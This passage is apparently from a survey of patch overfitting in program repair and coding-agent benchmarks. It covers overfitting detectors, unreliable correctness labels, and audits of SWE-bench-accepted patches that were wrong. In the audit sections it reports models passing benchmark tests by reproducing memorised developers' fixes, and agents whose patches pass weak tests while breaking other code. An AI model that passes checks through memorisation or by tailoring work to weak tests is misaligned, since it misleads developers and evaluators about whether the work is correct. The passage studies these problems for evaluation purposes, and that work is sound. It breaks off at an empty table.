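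The extra tests reduced regressions but seldom made an overfitting patch correct. Yu and colleagues read one randomly chosen new patch for each bug whose patch had changed. Only one overfitting patch had become correct, and the two patches that were correct from the start stayed correct. The patch that became correct was for the Commons Math bug from the theory section, where Nopol had added a condition that kept a block of code from ever running. With the extra tests, Nopol instead required the product to be nonzero, which has the same effect as the developers' fix. It found this patch in 21 of 30 runs.

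Rerunning Nopol for every generated test is slow. The average time was an hour or less for 28 of the 42 bugs, but more than ten hours for three. One bug took 24 hours, though Nopol alone had patched it in about 15 minutes.

### What could replace the developers' fix

The 72% for random testing and the 56% for PATCH-SIM don't show how much accuracy a method loses when it has to work without the developers' fix, because the two figures come from different patches and different labels. Ye and colleagues deliberately left PATCH-SIM out of their comparison because they were designing a method for researchers who have the fix, and they wanted fewer false alarms than PATCH-SIM had raised on developers' patches. Wu and colleagues propose evaluating each task twice, once with the reference patch and once with only the information available when someone opened the issue. Such a comparison is still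 needed, since PatchDiff, a newer tool that tests coding agents' patches, also relies on the developers' fix.

For open issues, Wu and colleagues suggest several replacements: explicit contracts, tests derived from the requirements, checks on behaviour that should stay the same, and review by a maintainer. A contract formally specifies a function's allowed inputs and the results it must produce, so a test generator can check any output against it. Few projects have contracts complete enough for this.

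Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used Pex, a test generator, to search for inputs on which small patched programs broke their contracts. The researchers also varied the test suites that guided the repair. Larger suites prevented some overfitting but could also reduce the number of correct repairs, because running the extra tests left the tools less time to try patches.

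## Detecting overfitting from the patch itself, and whether filtering helps

Running a patched program on new inputs takes time and requires some way to recognise a wrong result. A faster approach is to judge the patch by its code, as a human reviewer does. Tools can do this with hand-written rules, classifiers trained on labelled patches, or language models.

Two JFreeChart bugs, used as examples in *Enhancing APR with PRISM* (Song and Oh, 2025), show why it is hard to detect overfitting from the patch itself. Repair tools made almost identical edits to both, but only the first edit was correct. The first bug was in a function that lists the entries in a chart's legend. It should have stopped early if the chart had no data, but it stopped early if the chart did have data. The repair tool TBar fixed it by changing a comparison from "not equal to null" to "equal to null" (null is Java's marker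 for a missing object). The second function looks up a record and, if the record exists, returns the mean stored in it. A tool called jMutRepair made the same change there, so the patched function tries to read the mean only when there is no record, which crashes the program, and returns nothing when there is one.

### Rules written by hand

In 2016, Tan and colleagues proposed seven "anti-patterns", or kinds of edit (such as certain deletions) that they took as signs of a bad repair. A checker based on these anti-patterns rejects any patch that contains one.

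Song and Oh found similar patterns in the wrong patches that their tool PRISM had rejected. Of these patches, 37% left a variable unused that the program had used before, 19% made a function always return the same value, and 18% removed an error that the developers had raised on purpose. For example, one function in Commons Lang subtracts an end value from a start value. The patch makes it subtract the end value from itself, so it always returns 0.

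A rule against removing checks would have caught GenProg's libtiff patch, which reopened a security hole. But it would also have rejected GenProg's only two correct patches in the 2015 inspection, since each deletes an "if" statement. PRISM similarly rejected a correct TBar patch for a bug in the Closure project, because the patch removed a function call and left a variable unused. The mistake did no harm because TBar had also produced a patch that removed the variable, which PRISM accepted.

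Song and Oh turned their patterns into a rule-based checker and tested it on 1,829 labelled patches. It kept 82% of the correct patches and rejected 41% of the wrong ones.

### Classifiers trained on labelled patches

A program can also learn its rules from patches that people have labelled. ODS does this for Java. It parses the faulty and patched versions into syntax trees and describes the difference between them with several hundred features. A model of many small decision trees then estimates how likely the patch is to be correct. Other classifiers use embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes from the code so that similar code gets similar numbers. Song and Oh cite a classifier that combined embeddings with hand-designed features and correctly classified 76% of 2,147 patches.

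ODS relies on the assumption that patches with similar features are equally likely to be correct. It rejected both JFreeChart patches, including the only correct patch TBar had found for the legend bug.

PRISM uses features that describe what the patch does to the program's behaviour. It analyses both versions without running them and answers 66 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patch removes a certain crash or makes a function return a constant. Its learning algorithm then searches for a logical formula over the answers that

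maximises the share of wrong training patches rejected, while keeping at least 90% of the correct ones.

This objective treats the two kinds of error differently, whereas a classifier trained for accuracy counts them equally. Song and Oh tested PRISM on projects left out of its training data. When set to keep 90% of the correct patches, it rejected 34% of the wrong ones, compared with 20% for a standard classifier with code-based features like those of ODS.

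### Language models as judges

A language model can classify patches as correct or overfitting without special training. LLM4PatchCorrect does this by prompting StarCoder-7b, a small code model, with information about the patch.

Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026) tested it alongside four other detectors in *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*. Many earlier evaluations had mixed patches from unrelated experiments or added human-written ones to get more correct examples. To get the mixture a developer would see, Williams and colleagues used only sets of patches that tools had produced under equal conditions. One set has 798 patches from ten older tools, of which 127 (16%) are correct. The other has 169 patches from RepairLLaMA, a language model adapted for repair, about 37% of which are correct.

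| Detector | Older tools: correct patches rejected | Older tools: wrong patches accepted | RepairLLaMA: correct patches rejected | RepairLLaMA: wrong patches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PatchCorrect | 55% | 13% | 63% | 23% |
| Entropy delta | 46% | 51% | 21% | 77% |
| Invalidator | 8% | 65% | 11% | 88% |

LLM4PatchCorrect was the best of the five at rejecting wrong patches. Of the patches it accepted from the older tools, 40% were correct, compared with 16% for patches picked at random. But it rejected more than half of the correct patches. Invalidator, which executes the program, kept about nine in ten correct patches but also accepted most of the wrong ones. DL4PatchCorrectness, a classifier based on embeddings, rejected 73% of the older tools' correct patches and accepted 29% of the wrong ones.

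Entropy delta scores a patch by how natural its code is according to a language model. Its results differed greatly between the two sets. Williams and colleagues suggest this may be because code written by a language model looks natural whether or not it is correct. A detector can therefore fail just because developers start using a different kind of repair tool.

StarCoder-7b is far weaker than the models available in 2026, so these error rates may not apply to a current model. In a more recent comparison, Yang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to choose one patch from a pool of candidates. PatchFusion, which chooses by agreement among the candidates without using a model, resolved more tasks than the DeepSeek-based methods they tried. They measured only the final choice, so their results don't include separate rates for accepting wrong patches and rejecting correct ones.

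### Patches from an unfamiliar tool

*Practical Program Repair via Bytecode Mutation* (2018) introduced PraPR, which repairs Java programs by editing their compiled code. Jun Yang and colleagues (2023) collected 1,988 plausible PraPR patches, of which only 83 were correct, and used them to re-evaluate nine correctness checkers. According to Wu and colleagues, the learned classifiers and the checkers based on code similarity did worse on these patches than on the patches their developers had used. Checkers that run the program also rejected correct patches when the edits were complex.

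Accuracy is a misleading measure when so few patches are correct. The table compares a filter that rejects everything with a hypothetical checker that accepts 80% of correct patches and rejects 80% of wrong ones.

| Filter | Correct patches accepted (of 83) | Wrong patches accepted (of 1,905) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects every patch | 0 | 0 | 95.8% |
| Invented checker | 66 | 381 | 80.0% |

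The filter that rejects everything is useless but has by far the higher accuracy. In Williams and colleagues' experiment with real data, rejecting all of the older tools' patches would also have been more accurate (84%) than using LLM4PatchCorrect (80%).

Even the invented checker leaves a developer with 447 patches, of which only 15% are correct. A filter acts like a second test suite in the selection formula from the theory section, so it raises the share of correct patches only if it accepts correct patches at a higher rate than wrong ones. For half of the accepted PraPR patches to be correct, a filter would have to accept correct patches at about 23 times the rate of wrong ones. PATCH-SIM, which compares runs before and after a patch, fell far short of that. Of the PraPR patches it could process, it accepted 7 of 10 correct ones and 283 of 493 wrong ones, which raised the share of correct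 patches from 2.0% to 2.4%. In its original evaluation, it rejected none of the 29 patches labelled correct.

Nafis (2026), in *Decided or Open?*, tested a learned method for choosing among patches. It beat every baseline on Defects4J, but on two other benchmarks it lost to the simple method of choosing the patch that the models had generated most often.

### How reliable the labels are

All of these error rates depend on labels of which patches are correct, and people often disagree about those labels. The largest check on human labelling is *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018). Wu and colleagues report that 35 professional developers judged 189 patches in that experiment, with five independent judgments per patch. All five developers agreed on 118 patches (62%). The majority verdict usually matched the label from the researchers who had first published the patch. That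 is reassuring about labels in general, but the developers did not maintain the programs, so even when all five agreed, they could have missed something a maintainer would know.

In the RepairLLaMA data, people had marked 79 patches as overfitting without reading them, because they had already found a correct patch for the same bug. A detector that accepts one of these patches is counted as wrong even if the patch is correct. Nafis treated the 79 labels as unknown and calculated how much each pair of the five detectors could differ in balanced accuracy across all possible labels. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on correct patches and its accuracy on overfitting ones. No pair had a detector that was certain to score higher. The largest measured difference was about 10 points, but with the true labels, the higher-scoring detector could be anywhere from 42 points ahead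 to 11 points behind.

More tests may not settle such comparisons. Suppose two methods do equally well except on one bug, where they choose different patches that nobody has reviewed. A test can show that one patch is wrong, but the methods may still be tied, because no test can show that the other is right. Nafis proves more generally that if two methods would tie with every unknown patch counted as wrong, further testing alone cannot show that one is better.

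Stored test results can also be wrong. Language models sometimes reproduce the developers' fix exactly, and in the cases Nafis selected, an exact copy has to pass the tests. On bugs where GPT-4 and RepairLLaMA had both produced copies, the archive listed 33.5% of GPT-4's copies as failures but only 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's. A classifier trained on these records would learn to label some correct patches as wrong, more often for GPT-4 than for RepairLLaMA.

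### Fewer wrong patches or more repairs

A filter can help only by removing wrong patches that come before a correct one, and it does harm if it removes the only correct patch for a bug. To measure the net effect, Song and Oh took the patches of ten repair tools in the order each tool had produced them, applied several filters and counted the repairs that remained, treating each combination of tool and bug separately. In 213 combinations the tool had produced at least one correct patch, and in 176 of these a correct patch came first.

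| Filter | Correct patch first | Any correct patch left | Correct patches rejected (of 589) | Wrong patches rejected (of 1,348) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 176 | 213 | 0 | 0 |
| PATCH-SIM | 127 | 156 | 197 | 223 |
| ODS | 58 | 69 | 429 | 1,071 |
| Hand-written rules | 174 | 200 | 34 | 641 |
| PRISM | 185 | 213 | 7 | 329 |

A correct patch already ranked first in 176 cases before filtering, so a perfect filter could have gained only 37 more first-place repairs, while one that rejected correct patches could have lost all 176. ODS removed 79% of the wrong patches, far more than any other filter, but it also lost the most first-place repairs. PRISM gained nine while rejecting only a quarter of the wrong patches. Shibboleth, which reorders patches instead of removing them, reduced the number of first-place repairs from 176 to 152.

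PATCH-SIM rejected a third of the correct patches and only a sixth of the wrong ones, so filtering lowered the share of correct patches from 30% to 26%. TBar's legend fix shows how a correct patch can be rejected. It reverses a condition, which considerably changes how the program runs on passing tests, and PATCH-SIM treats such changes as a sign that the patch broke something.

PRISM's advantage is modest, and its own developers measured it. They chose the 90% setting because it removed the most wrong patches without reducing the number of repairs, which may have favoured PRISM in a test that counts repairs. They also based the hand-written rules on PRISM's learned formula, so the rules' good result is not independent evidence for rules in general. Still, ODS would be a poor addition to any of these tools, because it lost 144 of 213 repairs.

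The filters also reduced the number of patches a developer would have to read before reaching a correct one. Across the 213 combinations, PRISM lowered the total from 609 to 537, or about one fewer patch for every three combinations. ODS lowered it to 100, but partly because the total excludes any bug for which it rejected every correct patch.

### Comparison with picking patches at random

The 609 patches average fewer than three per repair, so a filter can save little work. In 2024, Petke and colleagues ran ten repair tools on Defects4J under equal conditions to find out how many patches developers would face. Williams and colleagues, who include Petke, report that a tool that patched a bug had typically produced only two different patches for it after three hours. The mean was 6.71 because the tools produced a great many patches for a few bugs. Petke and colleagues proposed that any detector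 should at least beat a developer who reads the patches in random order.

If a bug has N patches, of which K are correct, the chance of finding at least one correct patch among n random picks is

1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With ten patches, two of them correct, a developer has to read six for an 85% chance of finding a correct one. Suppose a detector keeps both correct patches and three of the wrong ones. Williams and colleagues assume that the developer reads all three wrong patches first, so they record four.

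They made this comparison for the 45 bugs that the older tools had repaired correctly at least once, and required the random reader to have a 95% chance of success. Random reading did at least as well as the detectors on 71% to 96% of the bugs, depending on the detector. For LLM4PatchCorrect, the figure was 34 of 45 bugs, or 76%.

These percentages make the detectors look worse than they were. For 16 of the 45 bugs every patch was correct, so no detector could have beaten a random pick, and Williams and colleagues count ties in favour of random reading. In their results for the other 29 bugs, LLM4PatchCorrect saved work on 11, tied on three, added work on one and rejected every correct patch on 14. The assumption that a developer reads all the wrong patches first is also harsh. In the example with ten patches, a developer who read the detector's five remaining patches in random order would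 have a 90% chance of finding a correct one within three.

The general result still holds after these corrections, since random reading did at least as well as each detector on more than half of the 29 bugs. It also holds despite the doubts about labels. Nafis found that random reading does at least as well as every detector on 85.7% or more of the bugs that RepairLLaMA repaired correctly, whatever the correct labels are for the 79 unreviewed patches. That figure also counts ties.

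Filters help more when a tool produces many patches for one bug. *Ranking Plausible Patches by Historic Feature Frequencies* (2024) points out that with fewer than four plausible patches, any ranking puts a correct one in the top three, if there is one. Its evaluation excludes such bugs and uses 168 others, which have 23,032 plausible patches in total. In Williams and colleagues' data, one bug in Commons Math had 18 wrong patches and one correct one. LLM4PatchCorrect rejected all 18 and kept the correct patch, whereas someone choosing patches at random would have needed 17 picks for an 85% chance of finding it. But a large pool does not always need a separate filter. PraPR's own ranking placed the correct patch, when there was one, between second and fourth among the plausible patches on average.

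The older tools produced only wrong patches for 47 of the 92 bugs in Williams and colleagues' data. A filter that rejects every patch for such a bug saves a developer from reading them all without finding a correct one. The comparison with reading patches in random order leaves these bugs out, as does Song and Oh's count of patches to read, so both understate how much reading a strict filter like ODS or LLM4PatchCorrect can save. Whether the saving is worth the repairs lost when the filter rejects correct patches depends on how much a developer's time costs and how much harm a wrong patch would do.

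These comparisons also assume that developers recognise a correct patch when they read one. In *Program Repair: Automated vs. Manual* (2022), participants judged only 26 of 44 patches correctly and took an average of 8.9 minutes per patch. Plausible but wrong patches made their judgments slower and less accurate. A developer who reads patches in random order may therefore accept a wrong one before reaching the correct one. Filtering out the wrong patch beforehand would prevent this mistake.

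## Audits of coding-agent patches that benchmarks accepted

Since 2024, several teams have checked whether patches that SWE-bench accepted really resolved the issues. Unlike GenProg, the agents never saw the tests that judged their patches, so they could not have tailored patches to them. When a wrong patch passed, the agent more likely misread the issue or overlooked a case, and the hidden tests missed the mistake. For this reason, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) caution in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that conclusions from classical repair may not apply to SWE-bench.

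### Reading the accepted patches

Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Bench+*, inspected patches from SWE-agent with GPT-4, which was then one of the leading systems on SWE-bench. The benchmark listed 286 of its 2,294 tasks as resolved by this system, and the researchers kept the 251 whose logs confirmed that every test had passed. Three of the researchers independently compared each patch with the developers' fix, and the whole team discussed any disagreements.

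| Verdict | Patches (of 251) |
|---|---|
| The issue or its comments contained the solution | 82 (32.67%) |
| Incorrect fix | 32 (12.75%) |
| Incomplete fix | 37 (14.74%) |
| Changes in different files or functions from the developers' | 9 (3.59%) |
| Correct, but different from the developers' fix | 76 (30.27%) |
| Correct, and more thorough than the developers' fix | 15 (5.98%) |

The 82 patches in the first row may be correct, but an agent's success in copying a solution from the issue is little evidence that it could find one itself. The 78 patches (31%) in the next three rows are the ones relevant to overfitting.

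Aleithan and colleagues give two corrected success rates for the system, 3.97% and 5.49%, in place of the original 12.47%. The lower rate counts only the 91 patches they judged correct. The higher rate matches the result of subtracting the 160 suspicious patches from the original 286, which keeps 35 patches with no confirmed pass in their logs. Both rates exclude the patches with leaked solutions. If those count as successes, the rate is about 7.5%.

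Some of the verdicts are open to doubt. One patch labelled "incorrect" lets code iterate over a Django set in reverse order. Aleithan and colleagues object that the agent reversed only the keys of the underlying dictionary, whereas the developers reversed the whole dictionary. The two versions should give the same result, because reversing a dictionary in Python yields its keys in reverse order, and Django stores the set's elements as keys. Some of the nine patches that changed different files may also be correct, since a bug can often be fixed in more than one place. A failing test would have settled such cases, as it did in the inspection by Qi and colleagues.

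The audit also covered the same system's patches for SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had created by having 93 developers remove unsuitable tasks. Of the 112 accepted patches, the researchers judged 25 (22%) incorrect or incomplete and found leaked solutions for another 37. The developers had looked mainly for vague issues and for tests that reject good patches, so it is unsurprising that some remaining tests accepted bad ones.

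### Running the rest of a project's tests

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue, so a patch can pass even if it breaks a feature tested in another file. Wang and colleagues measured how often this happened with three systems near the top of the Verified leaderboard around the start of 2025. The systems had 877 accepted patches in total: 311 from CodeStory, 301 from LearnByInteract and 265 from OpenHands.

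The researchers ran every test file in each project on both the agent's version and the developers' version. They counted a patch as wrong if any test passed with the developers' fix but failed with the agent's. To exclude unreliable tests, they repeated the relevant ones 20 times on the developers' version. They also ignored tests that check only coding conventions, such as spaces at the ends of lines.

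By this measure, 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) were wrong. The share was similar for all three systems, and removing these patches lowered their scores by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points. One of the 68 changed how Django encodes session data. The issue called for an older encoding under a certain setting. The patch produced one, but Django's existing function for reading the older format could not decode it. A test for that function already existed in a file that SWE-bench did not run.

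This fault is the easiest to correct because the tests already exist and need no new expected results. The 68 patches were also regressions that the agents could have caught by running the existing suite.

### Comparing behaviour with the developers' fix

Wang and colleagues then built PatchDiff, which uses a language model (GPT-4o mini) to write tests that distinguish two patches. PatchDiff traces which functions call the patched code and selects up to ten that the developers' tests call directly. The model receives both patches and the surrounding code, and writes a test meant to pass with one patch and fail with the other. PatchDiff keeps the test only if it passes all 20 runs with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

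PatchDiff found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). The projects' own tests had missed 215 of these. Aiming the tests at the difference between the patches seems to help, since two general-purpose test generators found no differences on a subset of 133 patches where PatchDiff found 56. But those generators often could not run on these projects, so the comparison is weak evidence of how they would do if they ran properly.

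A patch for SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, shows what the method can find. SymPy raises an error if a point has a coordinate with an imaginary part. Users can switch off automatic evaluation so that SymPy leaves expressions as written. According to the issue, SymPy then rejected even ordinary points such as (1, 2). The function that extracts the imaginary part returned an unevaluated expression instead of 0, and Python treated that expression as true.

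The developers changed the check for imaginary coordinates so that it raises an error only if a coordinate's imaginary part is known to be non-zero. CodeStory's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off. Both versions accept (1, 2), so both pass the benchmark's tests. PatchDiff generated a test that tries to create the point (i, 1), with an imaginary first coordinate, while evaluation is off. The developers' version raises the error, but CodeStory's creates the point.

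CodeStory's patch fixes the reported problem for every real point, but it is a case of regression introduction. The original code rejected (i, 1) in this mode, if only because it rejected everything, and the patched code accepts it. GenProg's libtiff patch also removed a faulty check instead of correcting it, and it passed for the same reason. However, CodeStory's patch disabled its check in only one mode, and an invalid point is much less dangerous than a security hole.

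A difference from the developers' fix does not prove that a patch is wrong, so Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be correct, and could not decide about the other 51. The 22 wrong patches had four kinds of fault:

- Eleven resolved the issue but broke something else, as CodeStory's SymPy patch did.
- Six resolved it only for some inputs. In scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one setting accepts a fraction between 0 and 1, but fractions caused an error. LearnByInteract's patch fixed some fractions and left others failing.
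- Three contained a harmful change that had nothing to do with the issue. One repeated a line of Django code, so a list received each entry twice.
- Two had plain coding errors in branches that no test reached, such as catching a type of error that the program never defined.

Regressions therefore outnumbered incomplete fixes in this sample. Of the 77 patches, 21 differed from the developers' patches because the agent added a change in behaviour, and only four because it left one out. Most of the rest made the same change in a different way. Eight of the 22 wrong patches were wrong because of an added change. Added changes are not necessarily overreach, since in 13 of the 21 cases the agent explicitly handled extra situations, for instance with an additional safety check, which a maintainer might welcome.

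The 51 undecided patches mostly involve details that are not in the issue. One of them addresses a crash in the plotting library Matplotlib when a user tried to save a figure for later use. CodeStory's patch leaves out the object that the figure is drawn on, so the figure lacks it when reloaded. With the developers' fix, the object remains available. The only request in the issue was for saving to work, and nobody can tell from it whether the difference matters.

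Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of the 877 accepted patches were wrong, which would inflate the three systems' scores by about 6.4 points. They applied the share of wrong patches in their sample to all 260 patches that PatchDiff flagged, then added the 23 that only the projects' tests had caught. This calculation treats all undecided patches as correct. Treating them all as wrong would raise the estimate to about 31%. The true share could be even higher, because PatchDiff may have missed differences in patches it did not flag.

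### Misread logs and stronger tests

Even a good test is useless if the benchmark records its result incorrectly. SWE-bench identifies passing tests by searching the test log for patterns written by hand for each project. Django sometimes prints a test's name on one line and its description and result on the next. In one such case, SWE-bench recorded the description, "Regression for #9362", as the test's name.

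*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) corrected these patterns and reassessed 45 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and 44 on the SWE-bench Lite leaderboard, both as of 15 December 2024. Lite is a set of 300 relatively self-contained bug fixes. The correction changed the lists of required tests for more than half the tasks in each set and showed that 64 accepted patches on Lite and 79 on Verified had failed. Early repair tools had similar trouble with harnesses that checked only a program's exit code.

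The researchers also used GPT-4o to write additional tests. They ran each test on the developers' version and on the accepted patches, and two researchers reviewed every case where the results differed. They found weak tests in 36 tasks. One task was to let seaborn, another plotting library, fit a curve to data with missing values. In the benchmark's test, each incomplete point was missing both coordinates. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that removes missing values from the two columns separately, then raises an error if the columns have different lengths. The patch passes the benchmark's test but fails when only one coordinate of a point is missing. If both columns had the same number of missing values in different places, it would probably pair up the wrong values without raising an error.

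Among accepted patches, 170 of 599 (28%) failed the new tests on the 23 Lite tasks with weak tests, as did 92 of 584 (16%) on the 26 such tasks in Verified. These percentages apply only to tasks already found to be badly tested. Together, the new tests and the corrected patterns exposed 176 wrong patches on Lite, roughly 5% of the about 3,450 accepted patches implied by the agents' published scores. Counting the wrong patches as failures changed 18 of the 44 positions on the Lite leaderboard. On Verified, two agents that had scored 55.0% and 54.2% tied at 53.6% after the corrections.

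*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified more aggressively and found a much higher rate. Its final tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 submissions that had previously passed, or 20%. According to Wu and colleagues, the SWE-ABS method writes tests with the developers' fix in view, checks how much of the code the tests execute, and uses deliberately altered programs to find mistakes that the tests miss. Before using the new tests, Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks. In 53 of them, they revised or removed tests that depended on some particular behaviour of the developers' fix and so could have rejected other valid solutions.

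| Audit | Accepted patches examined | Evidence against a patch | Patches with such evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues | 251 from one system | Researchers' reading | 78 (31%) |
| Wang and colleagues | 877 from three systems | Failure of the project's existing tests | 68 (8%) |
| Yu, Zhu and colleagues | About 3,450 from 44 agents (Lite) | Corrected logs and added tests | 176 (5%) |
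| SWE-ABS | 11,041 submissions | Strengthened tests | 2,184 (20%) |

These percentages can't be compared directly, because the audits examined different agents and tasks, and a stricter suite will reject more patches whether or not they are wrong. The 20% is especially hard to interpret because a test written from the developers' fix can easily require more than the issue does, as the 53 tasks show, and the researchers classified only 100 of the rejected patches by hand. The 8% is more reliable because the developers wrote those tests for their own purposes and the tests pass on the developers' fix, but it covers only behaviour that the projects already tested.

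### Tests that reject correct patches

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark it had helped create. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

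In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests were too narrow, meaning they required details of the developers' solution that the issue doesn't mention. One issue asked pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to show type information in its diagrams. The developers wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention, and their tests import it by name. An agent that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before any test runs.

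In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide because they checked functionality that the description left out. One change to SymPy fixed three problems in a root-finding function, but the task describes only the last. Models often fixed that problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two. Such a task favours agents that change more than they were asked to over agents that keep to their instructions.

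OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks it audited, but it audited only tasks that a strong model often failed. The flawed tasks number 82, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks had serious flaws. Wu and colleagues report that the Agentless developers inspected all 300 Lite tasks and found that 10% of the descriptions lacked necessary information, such as a required name or exact message.

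A model can pass an unfair test if it has memorized the developers' solution. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that a later version of Django had introduced this parameter. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three reproduced the developers' fix or details of the task description for at least some tasks, which suggests that this material was in their training data.

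OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It adds requirements and interface details to its task descriptions, partly to avoid unfair tests. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some tasks were too strict and others too vague or misleading, so not all of the 30% necessarily reject correct patches. A separate audit, described in the forum post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24% and mentioned tests that require the exact class names the developers used.

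When a benchmark accepts some wrong patches and rejects some correct ones, the errors partly offset each other in an agent's total score, which may therefore be roughly right or even too low. But rejecting correct patches doesn't fix the wrong ones that were accepted, and a developer who merges accepted patches will get those wrong ones too.

### What maintainers object to

Even a correct patch can be unacceptable to the project's maintainers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 agent patches for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and described the review in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). (PRs are pull requests, or proposed changes to a project.) METR took the patches from runs of five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (late 2025), and 265 of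 them had passed the benchmark's tests.

The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They worked much as they would in any other review, except that they could not run tests and ignored missing tests. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and would have merged only 68% of them, though their projects had once merged them all. Their decisions therefore involve a good deal of noise or changing standards.

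METR's results imply that the maintainers would have merged about 37% of the agent patches that passed, compared with 68% of the human patches. Adjusted for that human baseline, they would have rejected roughly half of the passing agent patches. The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and METR reached a similar conclusion when it counted any patch rated above 80% as a success.

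METR sorted the main reasons for rejection by seriousness:

- The patch did not resolve the issue or had bugs of its own ("core functionality").
- It touched unrelated code and broke it ("breaks other code").
- It worked but was too long, for example, or ignored the project's conventions ("code quality").

Only the first two categories are likely to indicate overfitting. "Breaks other code" also comes closer to capturing overreach than any test result does, because the maintainers considered whether the code was related to the issue.

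The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but the maintainers found more core failures among its passing patches. Claude Opus 4 improved mainly because patches that would have failed the tests now had only quality problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced fewer patches with such problems. GPT-5 did considerably worse on code quality than the Anthropic models.

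METR does not claim that agents cannot meet the maintainers' standards. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise after review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the quality problems. The maintainers' verdicts therefore measure how usable a first draft is but would be a poor estimate of how many patches are wrong.

METR also had the maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. They found that the tests had wrongly rejected a patch for only one task. The two audits looked at different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with OpenAI's. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely, and asked whether the tests could reject a correct solution. METR's sample included patches by weaker models, which probably had more real bugs, and METR would not have counted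 a correct patch in poor style as wrongly rejected. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining failures should come from flawed tasks.

### How far the results apply to newer agents

The best agent in the audit of the December 2024 leaderboards resolved 55% of the Verified tasks. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) reports a best score of 76.8% by September 2025, and by February 2026 the best score was 80.9%. Most of the audited patches come from agents that newer models have clearly outperformed, and the newest model in METR's audit is about a year old.

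A higher score does not necessarily mean that a smaller share of an agent's accepted patches is wrong. Better models propose more correct patches, but the tests may also accept a larger share of their wrong ones, as Iyengar found with programming exercises. A rough comparison of the scores that Yu, Zhu and colleagues published before and after their corrections shows that the ten best agents on Lite lost about 4% of their accepted patches. The ten agents ranked 28th to 37th lost about the same percentage, although they had resolved only about half as many tasks. METR found weak signs that the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions was widening over time, but these signs largely disappeared when it considered only models that had been the best at their release.

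Code quality has not clearly improved either. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compared two pairs of models on SWE-bench Lite. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 133 tasks to the older Claude Sonnet 4's 108, and DeepSeek V3.2 resolved 133 to the older DeepSeek R1's 79. On tasks that both models in a pair resolved, automatic code checkers found no consistent difference in quality. The main checker found no difference at all for most patches, so it may be too coarse to detect what a maintainer would notice. The study did not test whether the accepted patches were correct.

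Repeating the older audits with current models would help, but SWE-bench is no longer suitable for this. A model that has memorized the developers' fix can reproduce it, and its patch will pass any test derived from that fix. The audit would find few wrong patches even if the model made many mistakes on unfamiliar code. A fair audit needs recent issues that were not in the model's training data, and reviewers who know the project well enough to decide cases the issue does not specify.

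## Experiments with language models that repair against visible tests

The agents in those audits never saw the tests used to evaluate them, but many agents write their own tests from the issue and work towards passing them. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a patch that passes such a test is still wrong, using 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The idea came partly from Smith and colleagues' experiment with student programs.

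### Refining a patch against a generated test

Each task went through three steps, with the same model doing the work in all of them:

1. Agentless produced a patch. It generates up to 40 candidates and selects one, partly by running tests.
2. A test generator called e-Otter++ wrote a reproduction test, using only the issue and the unrepaired code.
3. If the patch failed this test, the model tried to make the two agree.

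In the third step, the model received the test, the functions that the patch had changed, and the logs from running the test on the old and the patched code. It decided whether the patch or the test was at fault and rewrote that one. The researchers scored each pair of patch and test as

score = ⅓ (the test fails on the old code) + ⅓ (it passes on the patched code) + ⅓ × (share of changed lines that it executes),

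where each of the first two conditions counts as 1 or 0. A rewrite replaced the earlier version only if it raised the score. The loop stopped once the test failed on the old code and passed on the patched code, or after 15 rounds.

The researchers ran the hidden tests only after this. These were the developers' tests for the issue and the project's relevant regression tests. The researchers counted a patch as overfitting if it passed the generated test but failed any hidden test.

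| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
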